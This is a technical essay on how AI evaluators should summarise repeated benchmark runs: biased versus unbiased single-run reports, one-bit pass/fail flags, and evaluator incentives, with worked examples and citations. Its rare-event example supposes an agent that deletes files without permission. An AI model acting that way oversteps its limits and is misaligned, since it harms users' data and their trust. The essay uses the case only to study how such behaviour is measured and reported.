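An uncertainty interval doesn't account for noise from anything the evaluator held fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that rewording the prompt, changing the temperature or using a different AI model as the judge can reverse a ranking. Standard intervals leave this variation out, and their coverage gets worse as the data grow because they shrink around the score for one particular setup.

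### What the reader doesn't need to know

An average of independent runs is unbiased whatever the shape of the noise. The middle run, which was the best unbiased choice in Proposition 5, is unbiased only because uniform noise is symmetric. To correct a report of the highest run, a developer needs to know that it was the highest, how many runs there were and how the noise is distributed. If runs are uniformly distributed within 5 points of the true solve rate, the highest of three is 2.5 points too high on average, and the highest of ten is 4.1 points too high.

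Not knowing the rule matters more when someone combines reports from several evaluators. Suppose ten evaluators each make three runs with this kind of noise. If each reports its average, the mean of the ten reports has a typical error of about 0.5 points. If each reports its highest run and nobody corrects for it, the typical error is about 2.6 points, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 2.5. If the reader knows to subtract 2.5, the typical error falls to about 0.6 points. So bias adds little error to pooled reports when every evaluator uses the same rule and the reader knows it, but a reader of public benchmark scores can rarely be sure of that. Miller points out that if two reports each give a score and a standard error, an outside analyst can test the difference between the scores even if the evaluators used different random subsets of the questions. The standard error of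 the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

Readers may also start from different beliefs, and the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro have modeled scientific reporting to such audiences. For the agent that passed three runs out of three, a company with no other information might use the uniform prior and estimate a pass rate of 0.8. Another company may have seen the previous version pass the same task 12 times in 20 and consider the two versions closely comparable. Hariri and colleagues allow for such evidence by adding the earlier results to the counts, which gives (1 + 12 + 3) / (2 + 20 + 3) = 0.64. Both companies can start from "3 of 3". But if the evaluator reported only an estimate that included its own prior, neither could replace that prior without knowing what it was. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors partly for this reason, so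 that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars.

(There is also an argument from incentives. Spiess has shown in other work that requiring unbiased estimates can restrain an analyst whose aims differ from the reader's.)

### Publishing every run

The most demanding version of this view is that evaluators should publish every result. Jiang and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that a science of AI evaluation needs item-level data, the result on each question. Arawjo used their collection of such data to test evalstats. A reader with all the results can calculate the average, the highest run or any other summary, and can correct an evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator ignored clusters, for example, the reader can recalculate the standard error, which they couldn't do with only the average and the published interval.

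The average can also discard useful information. When the scores from three runs are uniformly distributed, the midpoint of the lowest and highest is a better estimate than the average, and a developer who receives only the average can't calculate that midpoint. For pass-or-fail results from identical, independent runs, no information about the pass rate is lost, because the number of passes and the number of runs contain all of it.

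Published results can also have uses that the original evaluators didn't plan for. Qiu took the task-by-task results of 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, and asked how much precision an evaluator loses by drawing 40 tasks from only a few repositories. The results of ten randomly chosen submissions predicted the typical loss for the other 119 to within 3%, provided that the tasks came from at least two repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. A new team can therefore plan its evaluation without running a pilot. Wang used millions of question-level results to measure data noise and prediction noise across many models. Neither analysis would have been possible if each submission had come with only one number, biased or unbiased.

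The Canadian AI Safety Institute writes that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency", but it says evaluators should withhold some material, including questions about building weapons, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. These limits mostly concern questions and methods, and a table of passes and failures under anonymous task labels would usually reveal much less. The Institute also says that developers may need more detailed findings than the public, including a system's vulnerabilities. So confidentiality is a weak reason for an evaluator to send a developer one run instead of three.

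The developer's time and skill are a more serious limit. Three runs of a 500-task benchmark produce 1,500 results, and the person who decides whether to switch agents may read only the first line of the report, so someone still has to choose what that line contains. If the evaluator publishes every run, the developer can check that choice or make a different one, but this doesn't help a developer who never looks at the results.

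## Does the advantage depend on limits on what can be reported?

Yes, the advantage depends on such limits. In the model of Haghtalab and colleagues, the evaluator may send one of its runs and nothing else. If it could send any number, bias would give no advantage. If a rule reports a number R with a bias β that is the same at every true value, the evaluator can report R − β instead. The new report is unbiased and has the same variance, so the developer's loss doesn't change.

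The evaluator can't do the subtraction because it can report only a single run's score. When the runs were 21, 22 and 27, the evaluator sent 27 under the best biased rule, and the developer acted on 24.72. The evaluator couldn't have sent 24.72, because no run had that score.

An evaluator who had three uniform runs and could report any number would send the midpoint of the lowest and highest. The midpoint and the ordinary average are both unbiased, and their losses of 0.025 and 0.028 are lower than the best single-run report's 0.0356. The evaluator could add three points to the midpoint and announce the change, but this would only create a risk. If runs land within 5 points of the true solve rate, a developer who subtracted the three points would have a typical error of 1.58 points, the same as with the original midpoint, while one who missed the announcement would have a typical error of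 3.39 points.

### One more run, or one more word

Loosening the restriction slightly can be enough to remove the loss it causes. If the evaluator may send two of its three runs, it can send the lowest and the highest, and the developer can calculate their midpoint. With uniform noise, the loss is then 0.025, the same as if the developer had seen all three runs.

Even a one-word label removes the advantage of bias. Suppose the evaluator still sends one run but may mark it "lowest", "middle" or "highest". It could toss a coin and send either the lowest run or the highest. The reported number is then unbiased, because the two biases cancel on average, but the developer knows from the label whether to add 1/4 or subtract it. The loss is 0.0375, the same as if the evaluator always sent the highest run, and below the 0.05 from sending the middle run without a label.

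The evaluator can do better by sending the middle run when it is close to the midpoint, M. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.31 from a run marked "highest", adds 0.31 to one marked "lowest" and leaves a middle run alone. The evaluator sends the run whose corrected figure is closest to M. The two extremes always tie, so the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between them when the middle run is further from M. Let h be half the distance between the lowest and highest runs. Its density is 24h(1 − 2h), and the middle run's distance from M is uniformly distributed between 0 and h. Averaging the smaller of the two squared errors over these distributions gives 0.0047, for a total loss of about 0.030. So an unbiased rule with a label beats the best biased rule without one. Choosing the highest run over the lowest instead of tossing a coin would make the rule biased without changing the loss.

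### Who makes the decision

Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, partly explain why biased estimates so often look better in statistics textbooks. They distinguish two ways of judging a report. Decision risk is the expected loss if the reader does exactly what the report recommends. Communication risk is the expected loss if the reader combines the report with their own beliefs and then makes their own choice. For squared error, decision risk is the report's mean squared error, and communication risk is the average variance that remains in the reader's posterior (Andrews, *Recent Developments in Econometrics for Transparency and Communication*). In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, the developer corrects the report before acting, so the developer's loss is a communication risk.

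The two measures can rank the same pair of rules in opposite orders. Andrews and Shapiro's example is a trial of deworming medication, which governments will use to decide how much to subsidize the drug. Everyone accepts that the drug cannot reduce children's weight, but by chance the treated children may gain less than the untreated ones. The analyst can then report the negative estimate or replace it with zero. If governments adopt the reported figure, zero is always better, because it is closer to any possible true effect. If they draw their own conclusions from the report, replacing the estimate discards evidence, because a large negative estimate is a stronger sign than a small one that the drug does little. Governments that see the negative estimate can still rule out negative effects themselves.

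The same thing happens in a small invented example with an AI agent. A developer gives its agent a search tool that is equally likely to raise the agent's score by 2 points or leave it unchanged. The evaluator's estimate of the gain is off by −3, −1, +1 or +3 points, each with equal probability.

| | Developer adopts the reported figure | Developer forms its own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports every estimate as it stands | 5.00 | 0.75 |
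| Evaluator replaces negative estimates with zero | 3.13 | 0.83 |

The entries are expected squared errors. An estimate of −3 is possible only if the tool adds nothing, so a developer who sees it knows the answer, while an estimate of −1 is possible either way. If both are replaced with zero, the developer can't tell them apart, and the error rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

Researchers seem to act as if their readers will decide for themselves. Andrews and Shapiro cite a 1996 trial in which children given deworming drugs gained 0.9 kg on average and those given a placebo gained 1.0 kg. The trial's researchers expected positive effects but published the figures unchanged. So did the researchers who ran the three other trials with negative estimates in a later review of 20 studies.

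Andrews and Shapiro draw two general results from such cases. If one report can be computed from another, perhaps with some added randomness, it can never serve any reader better than the other. And if the analyst can report a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, no other report serves any reader better. The first result applies to the James–Stein estimator, which is biased. It pulls three or more separate estimates toward zero, which lowers their total mean squared error whatever the true values are. But anyone who has the original estimates can compute the James–Stein figures, so those figures can't serve any reader better than the originals. A reader who has only the James–Stein figures can't always recover the originals, because the version that Andrews and Shapiro consider turns a whole range of results into zeros.

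Neither result contradicts the three-run theorem. Nobody can compute the highest run from the middle one, or vice versa, so the first result doesn't rank the two reports. Both are worse than a report of all three runs, as the second result requires. So bias helps only when the alternative is also an incomplete report.

Andrews and Shapiro also show the value of allowing one more kind of message. In another of their examples, an analyst advises physicians after a trial in which every treatment did equally well. If physicians had to follow the advice, the analyst should pick a treatment at random, since recommending nothing would leave patients untreated. If physicians choose for themselves, "inconclusive" is the better report, because a physician with some other reason to prefer one treatment can then act on it. A company comparing two agents that tie in an evaluation is in the same position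 as those physicians. (With a single reader whose beliefs the analyst knows, this conflict disappears, and the analyst can just report the best decision for that reader.)

### When the report is a single yes or no

Some report formats allow too few possible messages to convey an average. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent three times on one task, each run passes with probability p, and the developer initially considers every value of p equally likely. Before reading the report, the developer's expected squared error in estimating p is the variance of that prior, 1/12 or about 0.083. A report reduces this error by the variance of the estimates it leads to, which statisticians call the variance explained.

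The four possible pass counts are equally likely. If the evaluator reports the count, the developer's estimate is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the variance explained is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.050. If the evaluator can send only one bit, a message with two possible values, the variance explained depends on what the bit reports. If it reports whether a majority of runs passed, the estimate is 0.7 or 0.3, each half the time, and the variance explained is 0.2² = 0.040. If it reports whether at least one run passed, the estimate is 0.6 three-quarters of the time and 0.2 otherwise, and the variance explained is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.030.

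Both bits are biased estimates of the pass rate if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. At a true rate of 0.9, for example, a majority of three runs passes 97% of the time. An unbiased bit would have to average p at every true pass rate p, so it would have to equal 1 with probability p, just as a single run does. It is therefore only as informative as one run, however many the evaluator has made. The developer's estimate is then 2/3 or 1/3, and the variance explained is (1/6)² = 0.028.

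There is also only one way to build such a bit from the number of passes. Let q₀, q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of sending 1 after zero, one, two and three passes. The bit is unbiased if

(1 − p)³q₀ + 3p(1 − p)²q₁ + 3p²(1 − p)q₂ + p³q₃ = p

for every p. Setting each qₖ to k/3 satisfies this, because the share of runs that pass averages p. If some other set of probabilities also satisfied it, we could subtract one equation from the other and divide by (1 − p)³. That would leave a polynomial in p/(1 − p) that equals zero for every positive value of p/(1 − p), which is possible only if all its coefficients are zero. So qₖ must be k/3, and the evaluator might as well pick one of its runs at random and report that. Using two numbers other than 0 and 1 doesn't help. To be unbiased they would have to lie further apart, and the message would depend less on the results.

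| What the developer receives | Variance explained | Loss | Error at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of passes | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| Whether a majority passed | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Whether at least one passed | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.183 |
| One run picked at random | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

The last column shows the error of a developer who reads "yes" as a pass rate of 100% and "no" as 0%. Even for this developer, the majority report gives a smaller error than the random run. The "at least one passed" report does so only for a developer who knows what the message means.

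The ranking of the reports changes when the behavior is rare. Suppose the evaluator is looking for an agent that deletes files without permission, and the developer's prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9 (mean 10%, variance 0.0082). Three runs show no deletions 75% of the time. The developer's estimate falls to 7.7% if there are no deletions and rises to 16.9% if there is at least one, so a report of whether there was at least one deletion explains 0.75 × 0.023² + 0.25 × 0.069² = 0.0016 of variance. The full count explains 3/13 of the prior variance, or 0.0019. The report therefore keeps about 85% of the count's information, compared with 48% for the majority report and 39% for the unbiased bit, which explains 1/11 of the prior variance.

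Ben Basat, Mitzenmacher and Vargaftik (2020) study a closely related problem in *How to Send a Real Number Using a Single Bit*. A sender knows a number x between 0 and 1 exactly but can transmit only one bit. The best unbiased method is randomized rounding, which sends 1 with probability x. Its expected squared error is x(1 − x), which reaches 1/4 when x is one half. The best method overall is to send 1 whenever x is at least one half and have the receiver read 1 as 3/4 and 0 as 1/4. The error is then at most 1/4, so the squared error is at most 1/16. Both methods improve if the sender and receiver agree on a list of random numbers beforehand. The worst-case expected squared error is then still at least about 0.07 for an unbiased method, but a biased one can reduce it to about 0.046.

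As with pooled scores, the usual reason for wanting an unbiased bit is that someone may average many of them, as Ben Basat and colleagues note. If 100 senders all hold the number 0.6, ordinary rounding makes each send 1. The receiver reads each 1 as 0.75, so the average is 0.75 however many senders there are. With randomized rounding, the average would typically be within 0.05 of the truth. An evaluator reporting one task to one developer doesn't need to worry about averaging, but a benchmark that adds up bits from hundreds of tasks may.

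### How narrow real reports are

No study has compared these rules on real evaluation reports, so applying the results above to current practice is an inference. That inference depends on how little a report contains and on whether the evaluator is allowed to compute what goes into it.

Most published evaluation results include little besides a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature setting. For the median benchmark, sources had filled in only 10.7% of the documentation fields.

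Allowing only one score is a limit on reporting, but not the kind the theorem requires, because that score could as easily be the average of three runs, or their midpoint, as the result of one. The missing settings are another reason to avoid a biased rule, because a reader who doesn't know how a score was produced can't correct for its bias. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

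Safety reports from the large developers contain more. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological risk evaluations. The criteria include statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. Only Google DeepMind's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test, and none of the three included a sample question. Reed and colleagues also show that a headline score can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, and when the test's makers later required every correct answer, o3 scored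 44% and o1 35%.

Developers already commonly report whether a model succeeded at least once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists pass@5 results (at least one success in five attempts) among the ways developers report tests of chemical, biological and nuclear risk. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model by the outside security firm Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on ten long cyberattack scenarios and succeeded at least once on nine of them. Readers need the average here because Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts. If all ten scenarios were equally hard, succeeding at least once on 90% of them would imply a success rate per attempt of about 54% with three attempts at each scenario, but only about 21% with ten.

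The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem by publishing a count. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. A developer with a uniform prior would estimate a success rate of 3/12, or 25%. If the Institute had reported only that the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which would have been no shorter, the same developer would have estimated 54%.

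One-bit messages do exist, usually as flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by reporting that the model has reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which triggers stricter safeguards. An official who acts on that one word receives something close to a bit. An unbiased bit would be absurd there, because the flag would depend on one randomly chosen result. But the flag comes with a long document. Some of its tables include 95% confidence intervals. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it stays safe in all n attacks, and plots the result for different values of n, so a reader can see the rule and how the result changes with the number of attacks.

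The transcript, the full record of what an agent did in one run, is probably the closest match to Haghtalab and colleagues' restriction. An evaluator can't average transcripts the way it can average scores, so a developer with time to read only one has to get one from an actual run. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because a transcript isn't a point on a number line and the developer can't subtract a bias from it. Nothing stops the evaluator from also writing "this happened in one run out of three" at the top.

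Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office all results relevant to severe risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Random samples alone would usually miss a rare behavior. If an agent deletes files in 2% of its runs, five random transcripts will include a deletion less than 10% of the time, so someone has to select a transcript that shows one. The AI Office can then read that transcript to see what the agent did and use the full results to judge how often it happens.

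## How the number of runs and the shape of the noise change the answer

A biased rule can do worse than an unbiased one even when the evaluator may send only one run. Haghtalab and colleagues found that bias helps when the evaluator has three runs to choose from and the noise is uniform, but proved that it hurts when there are many runs and the noise clusters around the true value.

### The theorem for many runs

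Theorem 6 in *Communicating with Anecdotes* shows that, with enough runs and noise that the paper calls well-behaved, the evaluator does best to send the run closest to its best estimate, and every biased rule does worse. Well-behaved noise is symmetric, with a density that falls steadily on both sides of a single peak. Its tails shrink at least exponentially fast, and the slope of its log density does not change too abruptly. The normal and Laplace distributions both qualify, though the Laplace has a sharper peak and fatter tails.

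The reason is that runs are most crowded near the truth. Let f(ε) be the density of the noise at a distance ε from the true value. With n runs, there are about n × f(0) runs per unit of length around the best estimate, and the nearest one may be on either side. Its distance from the estimate approximately follows an exponential distribution with rate 2n × f(0). The mean square of such a distance is 2 divided by the square of the rate, so Proposition 4 gives

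error added by the summary ≈ 1 / (2n² f(0)²).

A rule with bias δ needs a run close to a point δ away from the best estimate, where the density is only f(δ), so its added error is at least about 1/(2n² f(δ)²). For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the unbiased rule adds about π/n², and a rule with a bias of one standard deviation adds at least 2.7 times as much.

The proof is hard partly because the evaluator calculates its best estimate from the same runs. With three uniform runs, this dependence makes bias useful, because the lowest and highest runs determine the midpoint. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the dependence fades as n grows. The best estimate almost always falls within roughly 1/√n of the truth, so they can ignore other cases. They divide that interval into slivers so thin that each probably contains no run, and look at a wider strip on either side of the sliver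 containing the best estimate. Each strip contains many runs, but they are so close together that rearranging them within the strip hardly changes the estimate. The positions of the nearby runs are therefore almost independent of the estimate. The number of runs in the strips is also close to the number expected by chance, so the distance to the nearest run is about the same as if the estimate had not come from these runs.

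The theorem holds for "sufficiently large n" but doesn't give the number of runs at which the unbiased rule becomes the better one. The proof is little help in finding it. With standard normal noise and the paper's example strip width, n to the power −4/5, a strip would contain an average of 1.6 runs when n is 1,000 and about 6 when n is a million, and no evaluator runs an agent a million times. But the result could hold for much smaller n than the proof needs.

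### Three runs with normal noise

With normal noise, the unbiased rule already does better at three runs. In the worked example below, the variance of a single run is set to 1.

The evaluator's best estimate is now the ordinary average, which has a variance of 1/3. The middle run is always the closest to it. The three runs' deviations from the average sum to zero, so we can write them as √(2/3) × ρ times the cosines of three angles spaced 120° apart, where ρ² is the sum of the squared deviations. For normal noise, ρ² averages 2, and every direction is equally likely. The middle run's angle is within 30° of a right angle, and averaging the squared cosine over that range gives

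added error of the middle run = 2/3 − √3/π ≈ 0.115.

The highest run's angle is within 60° of zero. Its mean squared deviation is 2/3 + √3/(2π) ≈ 0.942, and its bias is 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.846. Subtracting the square of the bias leaves 0.226. Adding the average's variance of 1/3 gives the highest run a loss of 0.559, compared with 0.449 for the middle run. The table compares these losses with those under uniform noise, rescaled so that a single run again has a variance of 1.

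| What the developer receives | Loss, uniform noise | Loss, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| A run picked at random | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The middle run | 0.600 | 0.449 |
| The highest run | 0.450 | 0.559 |
| The average of all three | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When the noise is normal instead of uniform, the middle run informs the developer better than the highest. With uniform noise, the middle run has no influence on the best estimate and can be far from it. With normal noise, the best estimate is the average, a third of which comes from the middle run, and the highest run is more likely to be an outlier. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for coding agents. With normal noise of that size, the developer's typical error is 1.00 points with the middle run, 1.12 with the highest and 0.87 with the average.

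A smaller bias doesn't help either. A targeting rule with offset r sends the highest run if the lowest is within 2r of the average, and otherwise sends the middle one. Working through the same angles gives its bias as

β(r) = (3/√π) × (2Φ(√6 r) − Φ(2√6 r) − 1/2),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. As r increases, the mean squared gap between the reported run and its target changes at a rate of 2(r − β(r)). The bias stays below r until r is about 0.55, by which point the gap has grown from 0.115 to 0.20, and it never falls noticeably below 0.20 again. So the middle run is the best choice among all rules that move with the data.

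With uniform noise, on the other hand, the unbiased rule does worse however many runs there are. Theorem 6 doesn't apply, because a flat density has no strict peak. Take n uniform runs in a range of width 1, and let R be the distance from the lowest to the highest. The other n − 2 runs are uniformly distributed between them, so the squared distance from the midpoint to the nearest run averages R²/(2n(n − 1)). Since R² averages n(n − 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)), the added error is 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)). The midpoint's own variance is the same, so the total loss is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The highest run has a variance of n/((n + 1)²(n + 2)), which is n/(n + 1) times that loss. Its advantage is 25% with three runs, 9% with ten and 1% with a hundred. Haghtalab and colleagues present their example as a result about small numbers of runs, but the flat shape of the noise matters more.

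### The highest run compared with a random run

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, study a related problem in which a decision maker, here the developer, sees either one random draw or the highest of k draws, and knows which. Their answer applies to any prior and to any decision in which a higher action helps when the truth is high and hurts when it is low, so it doesn't require a flat prior or squared error.

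Let F(ε) be the probability that the noise in one draw is at most ε. The highest of k draws is at most θ + ε only if all k are, which has probability F(ε)ᵏ. Taking the highest therefore multiplies −log F by k, which raises the downward-sloping curve log(−log F) by log k without changing its shape. If the curve gets steeper toward the right, the highest draw has a narrower distribution than a random draw, and every increase in k makes it more informative. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this holds for normal and logistic noise. If the curve flattens, as with exponential noise, every increase in k makes the highest draw less informative.

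For Gumbel noise, where F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)), the curve is a straight line. The highest of k draws has the same distribution as a single draw, moved up by log k, so the developer can subtract log k and be no better or worse off than with one draw. For uniform noise, the curve first flattens and then steepens, so the theorem doesn't give one answer for all decisions.

Di Tillio and colleagues illustrate the result with two states and two actions, and the 2018 version of the paper gives the steps in detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company knows the new agent's true solve rate is either 22% or 25%, and wants to switch only if it is 25%. The noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the company sees one random run and switches when the measured solve rate is above 23.5%, it wrongly accepts a 22% agent 16% of the time and wrongly rejects a 25% agent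 16% of the time.

If the company sees the highest of three runs, it has to raise the cutoff to about 24.4% to keep wrongful acceptances at 16%. Each run of the weaker agent is below that cutoff with probability 0.944, so all three are below it with probability 0.944³ ≈ 0.84. Each run of the better agent is below it with probability 0.34, so the company wrongly rejects the better agent only 0.34³ ≈ 4% of the time.

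Exponential noise with the same standard deviation gives the opposite result. Runs can score far above the true rate but never more than 1.5 points below it, so the better agent never scores below 23.5%. With one random run, the company can set its cutoff at 23.3%, where it wrongly accepts the weaker agent 16% of the time and never rejects the better one. With the highest of three, the company has to raise the cutoff to 24.8% to keep wrong acceptances at 16%, and it then rejects the better agent 20% of the time. Any score below 23.5% shows that the agent is the weaker one, but the company doesn't see that score if another run scored higher.

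| What the company sees | Better agent rejected, normal noise | Better agent rejected, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| One random run | 15.9% | 0% |
| The highest of three | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| The middle of three | 2.4% | 0% |
| The average of three | 0.7% | 0% |

In every row, the company wrongly accepts the weaker agent 15.9% of the time. Di Tillio and colleagues compare the rules in the first two rows. They find that selection helps with normal noise, but only in the sense that the highest run is better than a random one. The middle run and the average are both better than the highest run, so the finding doesn't support a biased rule over the best unbiased one.

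The argument for bias is much stronger when the noise has a ceiling and a long lower tail. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that if the noise follows a reversed exponential distribution, the developer's beliefs depend only on the highest run. With three runs and a standard deviation of 1, the highest run, corrected for its bias, has a variance of 1/9, compared with 1/3 for the average, so one biased report is three times as precise as the unbiased average. An agent that sometimes loses points to timeouts or crashed tools, but has no comparable way to gain them, might have noise a little like this.

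### The noise in real benchmark scores

Scores on large benchmarks are probably closer to normal than to uniform. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the scores in each of their twelve groups for normality, and eleven of the groups passed. But each group had only ten runs, and a test on ten scores will miss many departures from normality.

A bell curve is also likely in theory, because a benchmark score adds up results from many tasks. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of the 500 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so about 187 tasks had mixed results. If results on different tasks are independent, each task adds at most 1/4 to the variance of the number solved. These 187 tasks would then give a standard deviation of up to √(187/4) = 6.8 tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 1.5 points. The sum of that many independent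 results would be very close to normal.

Some results suggest that scores have a longer tail below the average than above it. With a simpler supporting program, the same agent averaged 31.4%, and its ten runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. At temperature zero, it averaged 20.4% over ten runs, with a range of 18.2% to 21.4%. In both cases, the worst run was more than two points below the average, while the best was only one point above it. Two groups of ten runs are too few to establish a pattern, but a longer lower tail would make the highest run more useful.

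Smaller benchmarks have fewer uncertain tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 varied. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and 60.5% of its variance came from whether the agent reached a correct final state. A normal approximation is less reliable for 16 uncertain results than for 187, especially if a few of them carry most of the weight.

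Some of the noise comes from the scoring. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, scores across three complete reruns had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for one model and 0.70 for another. When an AI judge scored the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. An evaluator that reruns only the agent, or only the judge, could therefore misjudge both the size and the shape of the noise.

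Three runs reveal very little about the shape of the noise. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports three runs of the model MiniMax-M2 on the same eight programming contests, with average ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483. The best estimate is the average, 1606, if the noise is normal, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest ratings, 1658, if it is uniform. The gap between the two lower ratings is 5.7% of the gap between the highest and lowest. Three runs would be at least this lopsided about 10% of the time with normal noise and about 11% of the time with uniform noise, so the lopsidedness doesn't help the evaluator choose between the estimates. The evaluator therefore needs earlier data on similar agents to choose a rule, and it has to choose before it sees the scores. For whole-benchmark scores, the evidence so far favors sending the middle run, although nobody has tested the competing rules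 on such data.

### Pass-or-fail results

The results for continuous noise don't apply directly to a single pass-or-fail task. If an agent passes with probability p, the noise is 1 − p when it passes and −p when it fails, so its shape depends on p, which is the value the developer wants to know. Di Tillio and colleagues note that two-valued noise violates an assumption behind their theorems. The same three economists study a separate model with binary outcomes in *Persuasion bias in science* (2017), and find that a decision maker loses from selective reporting when the cost of accepting a treatment is high enough.

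A pass or fail can also hide large differences in behavior. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed set of software tests "collapses different trajectories onto the same score". Conversely, runs that begin identically can end with different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of an agent, at temperature zero, that were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

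For pass-or-fail results, the number of runs affects the two obvious one-bit reports in opposite ways. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior and learns only whether at least one of n runs passed. The chance that none did is 1/(n + 1), and the developer's estimate of p is then 1/(n + 2). The variance explained works out as

n / (4(n + 2)²).

The value of reporting whether the agent passed at least once is 0.030 for three runs, 0.028 for four (exactly the same as for one run picked at random), and 0.017 for ten. With ten runs, even a poor agent usually passes once, so the developer learns little from hearing that it did. The value of reporting whether a majority passed rises with more runs, from 0.040 for three to 0.046 for five, and approaches 0.0625 as the number of runs grows. An evaluator that reports only whether an agent succeeded at least once in five attempts therefore gives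 this developer less information than a single attempt would. The same report can still be the best choice when success is rare, as it was for the agent that occasionally deleted files.

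## When the evaluator wants a different outcome but is bound to its rule

The evaluator chooses the reporting rule, and it may not want what the developer wants. Suppose a testing firm wants the developer to think well of an agent, but must follow whatever rule it announces. It could announce a rule that informs the developer as well as possible, or one that sways the developer's decision.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that such a firm will announce the most informative rule, however strongly the firm favors the agent. But the proof relies on a particular kind of disagreement. If the developer faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to release an agent, the same firm may do best with a rule that is worthless to the developer.

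### Why the interest gap drops out

If the developer takes action a when the true value is θ, the evaluator's loss is (a − θ − Δ)², where Δ is the interest gap. Multiplying this out gives

(a − θ)² − 2Δ(a − θ) + Δ².

The first term is the developer's own loss, and the last is a constant. The two parties disagree only about the middle term, which lowers the evaluator's loss whenever the developer overrates the agent. But the developer knows the rule and subtracts its bias, so a − θ averages zero, and so does the middle term. On average, then,

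evaluator's loss = variance of the reported run + Δ².

No reporting rule can change Δ², so the evaluator picks the rule with the smallest variance, which is also the best rule for the developer.

With three runs, uniform noise of up to 5 points in either direction, and an interest gap of two points, sending the middle run gives the evaluator a loss of 5 + 4 = 9, while the best biased rule gives 3.56 + 4 = 7.56. With a gap of ten points, the losses would be 105 and 103.56. The biased rule's loss is 1.44 lower in both cases. Its mirror image gives the same loss, so an evaluator that wants the agent to look good has no reason to prefer a rule biased upward over one biased downward.

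Haghtalab and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general formula, in which the constant Δ² is replaced by the square of

Δ − (the rule's actual bias − the bias the developer subtracts).

An evaluator could shrink this term by sending higher runs than the developer expects. Commitment prevents this because the developer always subtracts the actual bias.

### Which assumptions the result needs

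The theorem assumes squared error, a constant gap between the two parties' interests that both know, a flat prior, and rules whose summaries shift with the data. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

The flat prior and the restriction on rules mainly keep the mathematics simple. If the developer has an ordinary prior instead, its best action after any report is its posterior mean. Posterior means average to the prior mean under any rule, so a − θ still averages zero and the evaluator's loss is still the developer's loss plus Δ². The conclusion therefore also holds for solve rates between 0% and 100%, pass-or-fail runs, and rules that don't move with the data. The developer doesn't need to know Δ, since its correction depends only on the rule.

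The two parties do need to share a prior. If the evaluator privately believes that the agent is worse than the developer thinks, it expects an informative report to lower the developer's opinion, and it will prefer a less informative one if Δ is large enough. An evaluator that thinks the developer underrates the agent has an extra reason to be informative.

Squared error matters because it makes the evaluator care about accuracy as well as a high action. An evaluator that wanted only a high action, with a payoff equal to a, would be indifferent between all rules, including the most informative one. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that persuasion is pointless for a sender with such linear preferences if the receiver updates correctly, because every rule gives the same average action. A rule that sometimes raises the developer's estimate has to lower it at other times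 by enough to cancel out.

### When the evaluator cares less about the truth

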